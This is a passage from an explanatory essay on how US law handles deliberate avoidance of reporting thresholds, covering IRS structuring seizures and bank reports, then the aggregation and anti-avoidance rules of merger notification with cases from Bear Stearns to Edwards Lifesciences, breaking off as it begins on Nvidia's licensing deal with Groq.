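TIGTA reviewed how IRS criminal investigators used this power in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. It drew a random sample of 306 investigations from the 431 in which structuring was the main basis for a civil seizure. It dropped five that did not fit the criteria, and for another 23 it could not tell where the money came from or whether any other crime was involved. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source or was connected to other illegal activity. The other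 26 involved crimes such as drug dealing and bank fraud. Counting all 23 unclear cases as involving other crimes would lower the 91% to 84%.

The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. Agents generally relied on the pattern of transactions to justify the seizure and interviewed the owner afterwards. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation or defence, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the investigators had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners pursued the case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

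These figures do not show that 91% of the owners were innocent of structuring. TIGTA found the pattern of transactions compelling in many cases and thought it might indicate tax avoidance. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that Richard Weber, then head of IRS criminal investigation, replied that the programme had never violated the structuring laws, which do not distinguish between legal and illegal sources. He was right about the sources, but TIGTA's complaint was that a programme meant to disrupt criminal enterprises had mostly taken money from ordinary businesses. The agencies involved also had a financial interest in seizures. Of the $57.5 million forfeited in such cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2015, $24.6 million went to state and local agencies that had helped.

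In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. Starting in June 2016, the IRS sent about 1,861 letters telling owners that they could ask for their money back.

Congress put a similar limit into law in the Taxpayer First Act of July 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured the money to conceal another crime. The IRS must also make a good-faith effort to notify the owners within 30 days, and they can ask for a prompt court hearing. The limit applies only to IRS seizures. The criminal offence is unchanged, so a shopkeeper who splits lawful takings to avoid a report can still go to prison.

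### When a bank has to suspect structuring

A bank must also file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions totalling at least $5,000 are designed to evade a currency transaction report. It might therefore report the four deposits of $9,000 even though no day's total was above $10,000. Since regulators can penalise a bank for missing a suspicious pattern, its safest course may be to report anyone who often comes close to the threshold.

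In October 2025 FinCEN and four banking regulators tried to discourage banks from reporting customers only because their transactions were at or near $10,000. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank has to file a suspicious activity report only if it has some further reason to suspect evasion, and that it doesn't have to document a decision not to file. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, considered it inefficient and unnecessary for banks to spend time and money reporting legitimate businesses for structuring.

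The guidance did not change the law, and its main point was not new. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for federal bank examiners, says that nobody should assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. It adds that the bank may need to look into the customer's history and should review the transactions for suspicious activity. Banks still need systems to detect structuring and must still decide when a pattern gives them reason to suspect it. They would probably have to report someone like Hastert, who switched to small withdrawals soon after banks questioned his large ones. The restaurant is an easier case under the new guidance, if the bank knows that the customer is a restaurant.

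### Twenty million reports a year

Financial institutions filed 20.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 56,000 a day, and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts roughly 167 million currency transaction reports over the ten fiscal years to 2023 (*Currency Transaction Reports*, 2024). GAO found that law enforcement agencies used only a small portion of them.

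Investigators reply that the reports are useful in many cases. According to the ABA Banking Journal, more than 87% of the investigations that IRS criminal investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. But this figure covers suspicious activity reports and other filings as well as currency transaction reports, and a related filing may not have helped start or prove the case. IRS's *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026) counts an average of 866,178 searches of currency transaction reports a year, though it is hard to know how many found anything useful.

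The same document gives percentages for how cases began: 89.3% from a suspicious activity report, 9.2% from a currency transaction report and 1.5% from a similar form that other businesses file. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises the system, presents the 9.2% as a share of all IRS investigations. The three percentages add up to 100%, so they are more likely to be shares of the cases that began with some kind of report. The Cato Institute also states that suspicious activity reports started 11.7% of all investigations. If that is right, currency transaction reports started only a little over 1%, which would strengthen its argument. However, an agent already investigating someone may also find an old report valuable, and nobody could have known when the bank filed it that it would be one of the few that mattered.

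Inflation explains part of the volume of reports. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO (2024) calculates that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and that an adjusted threshold would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Rising prices have cut the threshold's real value by about six-sevenths, without any official having to decide that smaller transactions needed reporting.

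Because the $10,000 threshold has not risen with inflation, splitting has become harder for criminals. In 1972 someone could deposit just under $10,000 at once without a report, but depositing the same purchasing power in 2023 would have taken at least eight deposits, which is slower and easier to notice. Inflation has also led many more ordinary businesses to make deposits near the threshold, which can look like structuring.

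In October 2025 Republican senators introduced a bill, the STREAMLINE Act, that would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. Even $30,000 is less than half of what the threshold would be if it had kept up with inflation. The American Bankers Association supports the bill, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The IRS, however, has called the current threshold a "key indicator of financial crime". The Treasury could also change the threshold without Congress, since it set it by regulation. In July 2026, members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the threshold, which was still $10,000. She told them that the Treasury's leaders were discussing the matter, although Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that they had left it out of a related rule proposal.

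A threshold of $30,000 would not stop splitting, because someone with $36,000 could still make two deposits of $18,000. But far fewer honest people would have enough cash for a bank to question their deposits.

### Whether to punish purpose when the money is lawful

The best argument for the offence is that the government often cannot tell lawful money from unlawful money until it has the report. If a lawful source were a complete defence, prosecutors would have to trace the money without the information the customer had kept from them. Reporting also places little burden on an honest customer, because the bank fills in the form, the customer pays nothing, and the form does not accuse anyone of a crime. People who make small deposits for reasons other than avoiding the report, such as not wanting to keep cash in the shop overnight, do not commit the offence.

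But someone who hides lawful savings from a burglar or a former spouse does none of the harm that the reports exist to detect. Many customers also do not know that the offence exists. In 1988 the Treasury proposed requiring banks to tell customers about it, but withdrew the proposal the next year. A customer may first hear about the reports from a bank teller and then ask to deposit $9,500 instead. That customer has knowingly tried to avoid a report, which is all the statute requires, while a professional money launderer is likely to be more careful.

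These objections are stronger against the punishment than against the rule. The government could treat split deposits as one and require the bank to file the report, without punishing the customer. Merger law has a similar avoidance rule. But if getting caught led only to the report that the customer would have faced anyway, anyone who wanted to avoid it might as well try. Some penalty is therefore necessary, and a modest fine would probably be enough when the money is lawful and the customer was not hiding a crime. The 2019 law moved IRS seizures in this direction, but the maximum prison sentence for structuring lawful money is still five years.

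TIGTA's findings are mainly evidence against how the IRS enforced the rule. IRS agents seized money because of a pattern of transactions and asked about the owner's purpose later, if at all. For an owner who could not afford to fight the seizure, the test in practice required little more than a series of transactions below $10,000. The purpose requirement can protect the restaurant owner only if investigators look into the reasons for the deposits before seizing the money.

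## Counting earlier purchases in merger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large purchase of shares or business assets to notify two American antitrust authorities, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and to wait before closing the deal. Whether a purchase is large enough depends partly on what the buyer already owns, so a company that buys another in stages may have to add its purchases together. Because the rules for doing this are mostly arithmetic, officials seldom need to ask why the company bought in stages.

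Before the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies could merge without notifying the authorities first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), supporters of notification compared undoing a finished merger to "trying to unscramble an omelet".

### The threshold and the wait

The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) set the threshold at $133.9 million, effective 17 February 2026. This threshold applies to all the voting shares and assets of the other company that the buyer would hold after the deal. The notice also updates a test of the parties' size. A deal of up to $535.5 million needs notification only if, broadly, one party has annual sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the parties makes no difference.

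The main threshold was $50 million in 2001, and the FTC now adjusts it every year for growth in gross national product. Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* (2026) gives the threshold before the 2026 increase as $126.4 million. Inflation has reduced the real value of the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, but the merger threshold tends to rise faster than prices, because gross national product also grows when the economy produces more. The act therefore exempts larger deals over time, even after adjusting for inflation.

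The wait is normally 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer made directly to shareholders. If the authorities ask for more information, the wait usually lasts until 30 days after the parties supply it. The authorities can ask a court to block the deal, and the text of the act on govinfo preserves their power to challenge it at any time, even after the wait expires. They occasionally challenge a deal that was too small to require notification. A company below the threshold avoids the filing fee (at least $35,000) and the wait, but it still has to obey the law against anticompetitive mergers. According to the Congressional Research Service, around 15–20% of American deals need notification.

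### Shares the buyer already holds

For shares, the calculation starts from what the buyer will own when the deal is done. Under the FTC's counting rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests*, the total is:

value of shares already held + value of shares to be bought

The shares a buyer already holds and the shares it is acquiring are both normally counted at their current value. Shaffer (2024), of the FTC's staff, confirmed in reply to a question about listed shares that the buyer adds the two holdings together. Under the rule, the buyer values the listed shares it already holds at their market price.

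Suppose an investor bought a million shares in a listed company for $60 each in 2016. They now trade at $90, and she wants another 500,000. Assume that she and the company are both big enough for the act to apply. Her old shares count at their current value of $90 million, and the new ones will add $45 million. The total is $135 million, so the parties have to notify. Counting the old shares at the $60 million she paid would give $105 million. If the price had fallen to $40, the total would be only 40 + 20 = $60 million.

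The ten years between the two purchases make no difference, because the rule has no look-back period. It counts in full all the shares she still holds, and excludes any she has sold, such as shares bought in 2016 and sold in 2020. Nobody has to work out the order in which she bought them.

A rise in the share price alone does not trigger a notification, but once a buyer's holding is worth more than $133.9 million, even a small further purchase can. To prevent repeated filings, the FTC generally lets a buyer that has notified once keep buying the same company's shares for up to five years without notifying again, as long as its holding stays below the next of several higher thresholds.

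### Assets bought within 180 days

A buyer of business assets, such as factories and brands, has no continuing stake in the seller to measure, and the FTC counts recent purchases instead. When the buyer signs a letter of intent (a preliminary agreement) for new assets, it must add any assets from the same seller that it bought in the previous 180 days and still owns, or that it agreed to buy in that period under an agreement still in effect.

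Suppose a company buys a factory for $80 million on 10 January 2026 and later wants to buy a second one from the same seller for $70 million. If it signs the letter of intent on 1 July, 172 days after the first purchase, the two factories count as one purchase of $150 million and the parties must notify. They must do so even if the deal closes in December, because the period is counted back from the date of the new letter. If the company signs on 15 July instead, 186 days after the first purchase, the second factory counts alone and needs no notification. However, a company that waits until then only to avoid notifying may fall under a separate rule against avoidance devices.

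An earlier purchase of assets does not count if the parties already notified it or if the buyer has since resold the assets.

The order of purchases can also determine whether a buyer has to notify. In an example in CustomsMobile's *Aggregate total amount of voting securities and assets*, a copy of a related FTC rule, a buyer that already holds a company's shares has to add their value to that of any assets it then buys from the company. If it buys the assets first and the shares later, it does not add the two, because the 180-day rule applies only when the later purchase is also of assets. With $80 million of shares and $70 million of assets, the buyer would have to notify if it bought the shares first but not if it bought the assets first, although it would own the same things either way.

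The FTC's overview of its rules reveals a larger gap. When a buyer totals its purchases from a seller, it never includes a whole company that it bought from that seller earlier. A conglomerate could sell the buyer one subsidiary for $100 million in March and another for $100 million in April, and neither sale would need notification unless the two were really one transaction. This is probably because the act counts shares and assets "of the acquired person", and by April the first subsidiary belongs to the buyer.

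| Earlier purchase | New purchase | Does the buyer add them? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a company | More shares in the same company | Generally yes, however old the first purchase |
| Shares in a company | Assets of that company | Yes, unless the parties notified the share purchase |
| Assets | More assets from the same seller | Only within 180 days, if the first purchase was not subject to notification |
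| Assets | Shares in the seller | No |
| A whole subsidiary | Another subsidiary of the same seller | No |

These results are hard to defend as a measure of harm to competition, because that harm depends on what the buyer ends up controlling. Their advantage is that a company's lawyers can usually work them out from a list of dates and prices.

Some purchases are exempt whatever the total. They include goods and land bought in the ordinary course of business, and more shares in a company the buyer already owns at least half of. An investor may also acquire up to 10% of a company without notifying if the purchase is solely for investment. This exemption depends on motive, because under the FTC's rules the investor must not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions.

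### Who counts as one buyer

A company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a purchase among its subsidiaries, because the FTC's definitions treat them as part of the same "person." A person consists of a parent that nobody else controls and everything it controls, directly or through other companies. Control generally means holding at least 50% of the voting shares or having a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. An individual who controls two otherwise separate companies forms one person with both. Spouses also count each other's holdings and those of their minor children.

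Suppose two subsidiaries of the same parent each buy $70 million of shares in one target. If the parent owns at least half of each subsidiary, it holds $140 million of the target's shares through them and has to notify. If it owns only 49% of one subsidiary and cannot appoint half its directors, that subsidiary may count as a separate buyer, and the two $70 million holdings would not be added together.

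The 50% test is easy to apply, but it can fail to group companies that act together. Control by the same foreign state, for instance, does not by itself make two companies one person. A buyer cannot keep shares out of its total by using a stockbroker or agent, however, because the rules attribute shares to whoever benefits from owning them.

### Two years in Europe, three in Australia

The EU looks back further than the United States. Under Article 5(2) of its 2004 Merger Regulation, two or more transactions between the same parties within two years count as a single deal, dated to the last transaction. The thresholds depend on turnover, not the deal's price. The rule covers whole companies as well as assets, so the buyer of the conglomerate's two subsidiaries would have to count them together even if it bought the second eighteen months after the first.

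A two-year period makes waiting much less attractive, since few companies will postpone a good deal that long to avoid a filing. But the first deal may have closed well before the second one brings it into review. By then the buyer may have combined the businesses, which notification is meant to prevent.

Australia, where merger notification became mandatory on 1 January 2026, also counts purchases from different sellers. Under the Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Notification of Acquisitions) Determination 2025* (2026), the buyer adds the target's Australian revenue to that of businesses it bought in the three years before the new contract. It counts only businesses that mainly deal in the same or competing goods or services. If the buyer and target together have revenue of at least A$200 million, the buyer must notify once the three-year total reaches A$50 million. If the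 buyer's own group has revenue of at least A$500 million, the threshold for that total is A$10 million.

A veterinary chain with revenue of A$300 million might buy one group of clinics a year, each from a different family and each with revenue of A$18 million. If all three contracts fall within the three years, the running totals are A$18 million, A$36 million and A$54 million, so the third purchase needs notification.

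A purchase that had to be notified only because of this count stays in the total, so if the chain buys a fourth group soon afterwards, it has to notify that purchase too. Under the American rule for assets, by contrast, an earlier purchase that was subject to notification drops out of the total, so the count starts again from zero.

The Australian rule leaves out businesses with revenue below A$2 million. A chain could buy a hundred clinics with revenue of A$1.9 million each, in separate deals, and gain A$190 million of revenue without any of the purchases being counted. The exemption saves large companies from having to track every small business they buy, but it also reopens part of the gap that the rule was meant to close. The rule is also broad, because it ignores geography. It counts a clinic in Perth together with one in Sydney, although the two don't compete for the same pet owners.

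Australia's two largest supermarket chains, Coles and Woolworths, must notify the competition regulator, the ACCC, of every purchase of a supermarket business, whatever its size, according to the ACCC's guide *About thresholds and exemptions*. For these two chains, the government did not rely on counting earlier purchases.

Wide coverage burdens harmless deals. The law firm Corrs' *Australia's new merger control regime* (2026) projected about 700 notifications for the year, compared with the 300 to 500 the Treasury had expected, and took the heavy use of waivers as a sign that the rules were catching many harmless deals. A waiver lets a company skip the full notification when a deal plainly raises no concern. Another firm, Gilbert + Tobin, counted 143 notifications and 244 decided waiver applications in the first half of 2026, so the projection of 700 probably includes waivers. Of the 362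 matters the regulator had finished considering, 345 ended in a waiver or approval at the first stage. These figures cover all the thresholds together, so they do not show how much work the three-year count adds. Waivers took only about 13 business days on average, which limits the burden on harmless deals.

Australia's regulator can also consider the buyer's earlier purchases when it judges the deal. In August 2026 it began an in-depth review of Vets Central's plan to buy Hills Veterinary Centre. Gilbert + Tobin report that this is the first case under the new regime in which the regulator has said it is considering the cumulative effect of the buyer's purchases over the previous three years. Vets Central had bought another clinic within 10 kilometres of Hills on 10 July 2023, and the notification for Hills took effect on 1 July 2026, nine days before three years had passed. The regulator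 had granted eight of the nine waivers Vets Central had applied for, refusing only the one for Hills.

### Many small firms from different sellers

American law has no general rule for adding up purchases from different sellers. If a company buys twenty dental practices from twenty owners for $10 million each, it spends $200 million, but it never holds more than $10 million of any one seller's business. It could buy every practice in a city this way without notifying anyone. Buying many small competitors is called a roll-up, and private equity firms often do it.

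The FTC has challenged such a series under general antitrust law. In September 2023 it sued US Anesthesia Partners, which had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas, and Welsh Carson, the private equity firm that helped create it. The FTC alleged that the purchases together gave the company the power to raise prices. In May 2024 a federal judge dismissed the claims against Welsh Carson but let those against the company continue. Welsh Carson settled with the FTC in January 2025 and accepted limits on its role in the company. The ruling suggests that a series of completed purchases is open to challenge, but the FTC brought the case more than ten years after the first purchase.

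In December 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department published new merger guidelines. Under the eighth guideline, when a merger is part of a series of acquisitions, the authorities may examine the whole series. In February 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the guidelines would stay in force. The guidelines explain how the authorities analyse a merger, but they do not bind courts or require any company to report a purchase below the threshold.

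The FTC also tried to learn about earlier purchases through the notification form. From February 2025, a new version required the parties to disclose certain acquisitions from the previous five years, partly to reveal roll-ups. The FTC estimated that an average filing would take 68 hours to prepare, up from 37. A federal court in Texas struck down the new form in February 2026 because the FTC had not shown that its benefits justified its costs. The court noted that the FTC could not name one illegal merger from the 46 years the old form was in use that the new form would have prevented. The FTC appealed, but in March the appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service.

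The court's observation is less persuasive for a series than for a single large merger, because small purchases that nobody investigates leave little evidence that they were illegal. But even the new form required a buyer to disclose its small purchases only when it made a purchase large enough to notify, so the buyer of the twenty dental practices would never have to disclose them.

Two Senate bills would start counting housing purchases from different sellers together. One, the HART Act, would treat all the residential property a person acquires in a calendar year as a single acquisition. Someone could still buy $100 million of houses in December and another $100 million in January without the two being added together, because the total would reset on 1 January. Australia's three-year period has no such gap because it runs back from each new contract.

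### What happened when the threshold rose

The gap matters more if companies choose different deals when they do not have to notify the authorities. Thomas Wollmann, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied this in a 2019 article on what he called "stealth consolidation". The original act covered purchases above $15 million, along with some smaller ones that gave the buyer at least 15% of a company. When Congress raised the threshold to $50 million in 2001, it exempted many deals but left the rules for larger ones much as they were. Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with the larger ones before and after the change, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in merger activity, would not distort the comparison.

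He found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply relative to the larger deals. He concluded that the prospect of notification had been deterring these mergers. This fits Kaplow's argument that harmful activity moves to where a rule does not apply. The comparison does not show that the additional mergers raised prices, and some may have made the companies more efficient. It is also not direct evidence of splitting, since a company that buys one small competitor has not split a larger purchase.

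However, a serial buyer benefits from the same exemption at every purchase. Lowering the threshold would make its deals notifiable, but so many other small deals would also need notification that the burden could be very high. Counting a buyer's purchases across sellers, as Australia does, is less burdensome because a company that buys one small competitor and then stops would still have nothing to file.

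## Deals arranged to avoid merger notification

Because the counting rules are mostly arithmetic, a company's lawyers can tell in advance which purchases will need notification and look for ways to arrange a purchase to avoid it. The FTC therefore also has a general avoidance rule, Rule 801.90. Under its text, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 801.90*, officials disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act and apply the act to the substance of the deal.

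The rule has no penalty of its own. But once officials disregard a device, the parties have usually completed a notifiable deal without giving notice, and the act sets a civil penalty for each day they remain in violation. The maximum was $10,000 a day in the 1980s and had risen to $42,530 by 2019.

An FTC example shows how a split sale can stay below the threshold even when purchases are added together. Company A owns twenty hardware stores, each a separate corporation, and agrees to sell them all to company B. They sign five contracts, each for four stores and $12 million, and complete them on five successive days. The total price is $60 million, above the act's basic threshold of $50 million (the figure before annual adjustments). But the running total never rises above $12 million, because stores that B has already bought drop out of the count. Under Rule 801.90, the five contracts count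 as one purchase if the companies divided the sale to avoid notifying.

The FTC could close this gap by changing how it counts, as the EU has done with its two-year rule, but lawyers could then exploit some other detail of the rules. In another of the FTC's examples, a company sets up a subsidiary with assets of $3,000 and sells half of it to a partner for $1,500. Each of them then puts in more than $50 million. The first sale is far too small to notify, and the large investments are exempt because each partner already owns half of the subsidiary. The exemption is sensible in ordinary cases, but here it would let the partners create a large joint venture without notification.

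### Shares bought through Bear Stearns

In the 1980s the notification threshold was $15 million, and some investors avoided it with the help of an investment bank. Their main worry was probably that notifying would reveal their plans early, rather than the antitrust review itself. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that an investor could reach $15 million long before holding 5% of a large company, the level at which securities law required disclosure. Anyone who notified the authorities, including a hostile bidder, also had to tell the target company.

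An investor first bought some shares directly. A bank then bought more, and the two agreed on options that let the investor buy the bank's shares later and let the bank make the investor buy them. The investor notified the authorities and took over the bank's shares after the waiting period. Until then, it held less than $15 million of shares on paper. The bank's purchase concealed a transfer to the investor, because the options had already passed the risk of price changes to the investor. If the shares rose, the investor would buy them at the agreed price, and if they fell, the bank would insist on selling.

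The government brought three cases of this kind in the spring of 1988. All three involved the firm Bear Stearns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. to Crack Down on Antitrust Rules*. Wickes, which had bought shares in Owens-Corning Fiberglas, agreed to pay $300,000 (Justice Department, *Motion for Entry of Judgment*, 1988). First City Financial, the Belzberg family's company, agreed to pay $400,000 over its shares in Ashland Oil.

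The third defendant was Donald Trump. The Justice Department's *Complaint for Civil Penalties for Violation of Premerger Reporting Requirements* gives the dates of his purchases and notifications. He bought shares in Holiday Corporation between 7 and 19 August 1986. On 22 August Bear Stearns began buying more for him, which took the total above $15 million. He notified the authorities on 10 October, while the purchases were continuing, and the waiting period ended on 9 November. Four days later, he and Bear Stearns both bought shares in Bally Manufacturing and passed the threshold the same day. He notified the authorities of that purchase on 26 November.

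The government counted 80 days of violation for Holiday and 69 for Bally, so the maximum penalty was $1.49 million. Trump paid $750,000 without admitting that he had broken the law. The FTC's *Donald Trump Agrees to Settle Government Charges He Violated Premerger Notification Requirements* (1988) records that one of the five commissioners dissented because he wanted an injunction as well.

Lawyers usually describe these as avoidance cases, but the complaint against Trump does not cite Rule 801.90. It alleges that Bear Stearns was his agent, so he would already have held the shares under the ordinary counting rules. This argument requires proof of whom the bank was buying for, but not of motive. The notification cases settled, so no judge had to decide the point. In a separate securities case that June, however, a federal judge found that First City had "parked" most of its Ashland shares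 with Bear Stearns to get around a disclosure rule. He ordered First City to give up $2.7 million in profits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. District Judge Barrington D. Parker ruled* (1988).

### Beazer's 49% partnership

Beazer, a British construction company, used a more elaborate arrangement to buy Koppers, a producer of construction materials in Pittsburgh. According to the Justice Department's complaint, Beazer made its plan in September 1987 and began buying shares through a subsidiary. On 16 October, when the subsidiary held about $14 million of shares, it formed a partnership with companies owned by Shearson Lehman and National Westminster Bank. Beazer had 49% of the partnership, Shearson Lehman 46.1% and National Westminster 4.9%. The partnership then did most of the buying.

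| Date | Beazer's subsidiary | Partnership | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 1987 | $14 million | None | $14 million |
| 19 October 1987 | About $14 million | $8 million | About $22 million |
| 2 March 1988 | $14.8 million | $48 million | About $63 million |

No partner held half of the partnership, so under the counting rules nobody controlled it and the shares it held did not count toward Beazer's total. The partnership was also too small to have to file its own notification, because it was new and had no regular balance sheet.

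The partnership agreement, however, gave Beazer sole authority to act for the partnership. It also let Beazer buy out the two financial firms, and let them require Beazer to do so, for the money they had put in plus 25% a year, whatever Koppers was worth by then. The firms were in effect lenders, and only Beazer stood to gain or lose with the value of Koppers, so the purchases made through the partnership were really Beazer's own.

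Beazer notified the authorities on 3 March 1988, the day it made a public offer for the rest of the shares. The waiting period ended on 18 March, and that day the Justice Department alleged that the takeover would harm competition in southern California's market for aggregates, such as gravel. The bidding company agreed to give up Koppers' interest in a plant there. The takeover did not go through until June, so the authorities could still solve this problem, but Beazer had already built up its $63 million holding by the time they heard of the plan.

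The government counted 152 days of violation. Beazer settled in August 1992 for $760,000, or $5,000 a day, half the maximum. The FTC's *Beazer PLC Agrees to Pay $760,000 Civil Penalty* (1992) notes that one commissioner, Mary Azcuenaga, voted against the settlement because she saw no reason to believe that Beazer had broken the law.

### Canon, Toshiba and a $900 sale

In the bank cases and Beazer's, the buyer wanted to acquire shares before anyone knew, whereas Canon and Toshiba wanted to meet an accounting deadline. Toshiba was in financial trouble after irregularities in its accounts became public in 2015, and it needed to record the sale of its subsidiary Toshiba Medical Systems by the end of its financial year on 31 March 2016. According to FTC (2019), the two companies admitted that they could not complete an ordinary sale in time because of the waiting periods in various countries'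 merger laws.

In March 2016 Toshiba divided ownership of its subsidiary Toshiba Medical into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share, and options to acquire almost 135 million ordinary voting shares. Toshiba sold the voting shares for $900 to MS Holding, a company created for the purpose, and at the same time sold Canon the non-voting share and the options for about $6 billion. Formally, neither sale needed notification. That December, after notifying the American authorities and receiving clearance, Canon used the options to take control. Toshiba Medical then bought back MS Holding's shares at a price fixed in advance.

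The $900 sale concealed the transfer. MS Holding had all the votes but would receive the same sum however the business did. The government alleged that it "bore no risk of loss, and no meaningful benefit of gain", and that Canon had both the risk and the benefit. The government also alleged that MS Holding made no effort to take part in running the business, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019). Mondaq reports that when Canon bought the options, it announced that it intended to make Toshiba Medical a subsidiary.

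Canon did notify the authorities of the purchase, but about nine months late. The FTC's staff argued that filing late is as serious as never filing, because the act is meant to keep the two businesses as they are until the review is over. Any objection from the authorities that autumn would have come after Toshiba had sold everything and been paid.

The two companies settled in June 2019 for $2.5 million each, together less than a thousandth of the price. A company that urgently needs $6 billion by the end of the month might consider that penalty worth paying to get the money on time.

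### Where the benefit comes from

After the settlement, the FTC's staff tried to reduce Rule 801.90 to whether the benefit that motivates a structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's wish to escape bankruptcy was legitimate and had nothing to do with harming competition, but the structure helped only because it let the companies skip the waiting period. A structure that saves tax for reasons unrelated to filing is not an avoidance device, even if it also makes a filing unnecessary.

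HSF Kramer quotes a second version of the test, from 2020, in which the staff asked whether the parties would have chosen the same structure if they had not had to file and wait. This version is clearer when motives are mixed. Parties whose structure saves both tax and three months of waiting pass if the tax saving alone would have persuaded them to use it. Under the first version, it is hard to say which benefit was the motive.

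Either version would, on its own, catch lawful deals. Suppose two companies settle on a price of $133 million for a business because the threshold is $133.9 million. The benefit of taking the last $900,000 off the price comes from avoiding a filing, but the FTC's staff accept that a purchase really below the threshold breaks no rule, whatever the buyer intended. The government therefore has to show both that the parties chose the structure to avoid or delay a filing and that the deal, described accurately, required one.

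The second requirement was the main difficulty in a case that the FTC settled in July 2026. The heart-device maker Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech on 22 July 2024 for $115 million, when the threshold was $119.5 million. It also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis. Arnold & Porter's *FTC and DOJ Secure $12 Million Settlement for HSR Act Violations* (2026) describes the government's evidence that this was all one deal. The parties had negotiated the two payments together and sent both term sheets in a single email, and Edwards had written in its own messages about staying "below the threshold". The day after buying JC Medical, Edwards agreed to buy that company's only American competitor in trials of a certain heart valve, but a court blocked the purchase in January 2026.

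The two payments add up to $140 million, but Edwards also received securities in Genesis for its $25 million. If those securities were worth that much, the price of JC Medical was below the threshold, and the messages show only that Edwards wanted it to be. The government alleged that the investment was a disguised part of the price. Without the investment, the price was $2.7 million below the threshold, counting $1.8 million for payments that depended on JC Medical's later progress, so the government would have needed to prove its claim for only a little over a tenth of the investment.

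The FTC called the combined penalty of $12 million the largest ever for failing to file. Edwards paid $10 million of it, about a quarter of the maximum according to the National Law Review. The company maintains that it complied with the law.

The staff's question is harder to apply when a deal closes in two stages with a filing between them. Suppose a company agrees to issue $200 million of new shares to an investor. The investor pays for $130 million of them now, notifies the authorities, and pays for the other $70 million only if they don't object. Delaying the filing lets the investor get the first shares without waiting. HSF Kramer nevertheless considers the arrangement lawful. The investor holds less than the threshold until the review is over, and if the authorities object, the second purchase never happens. Canon, by contrast, had paid for everything before it filed.

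HSF Kramer gives another example that resembles Beazer's partnership. Two companies each take 49% of a new company and an outsider takes 2%, so that nobody controls the new company and it is too small to have to notify the authorities of a purchase. The firm thinks the authorities have a case if there is an understanding that the outsider will sell its stake later, but not if the outsider really keeps it, even though the parties chose these percentages to avoid filing. This is only a law firm's opinion, but it fits the Bear Stearns, Beazer and Canon cases, in which the arrangement that avoided or delayed the filing was temporary.

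The same reasoning probably applies to a buyer of factories who waits until day 181 so that an earlier purchase no longer counts. If the buyer and seller agreed on both factories at the start, the wait only hides a single deal. If they agreed on only one and the seller was free to sell the other elsewhere in the meantime, the buyer risked losing the second factory by waiting, and the purchases are much easier to defend as separate.

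### Novo Nordisk's offer for Metsera

Late in 2025, the FTC used the Canon case as a warning. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, wanted to buy Metsera, a developer of weight-loss drugs that had already agreed to sell itself to Pfizer. According to HSF Kramer, Novo Nordisk proposed to pay $6 billion in cash upfront for convertible stock, and Metsera would pass the cash to its shareholders. Both steps would happen before Novo Nordisk filed for review and received clearance.

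On 4 November the FTC wrote to both companies' lawyers that the structure appeared to resemble Canon's. It said firms could not escape review by "disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps" and leaving the filing until last. In both structures, the buyer pays before the authorities review the deal. Once Metsera's shareholders had received $6 billion, Novo Nordisk would have borne most of the risk and would have found it very difficult to get the money back if the authorities objected.

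Pfizer eventually bought Metsera, so nobody had to decide whether the proposal broke the rule. The FTC's letter had an advantage over a penalty because it arrived before the deal closed. Beazer settled almost five years after it passed the threshold, Canon and Toshiba three years after their sale, and Edwards two. But the FTC could write in time only because it knew about the proposal, and parties who avoid filing often announce nothing. Edwards and Genesis, for example, did not announce the sale of JC Medical when they completed it.

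### Nvidia's licence from Groq

In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant supplier of chips for AI, made a deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running trained AI models. Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, along with its president and core engineers. Groq remained an independent company with a cloud-computing service. Lawyers call this kind of deal an "acquihire".

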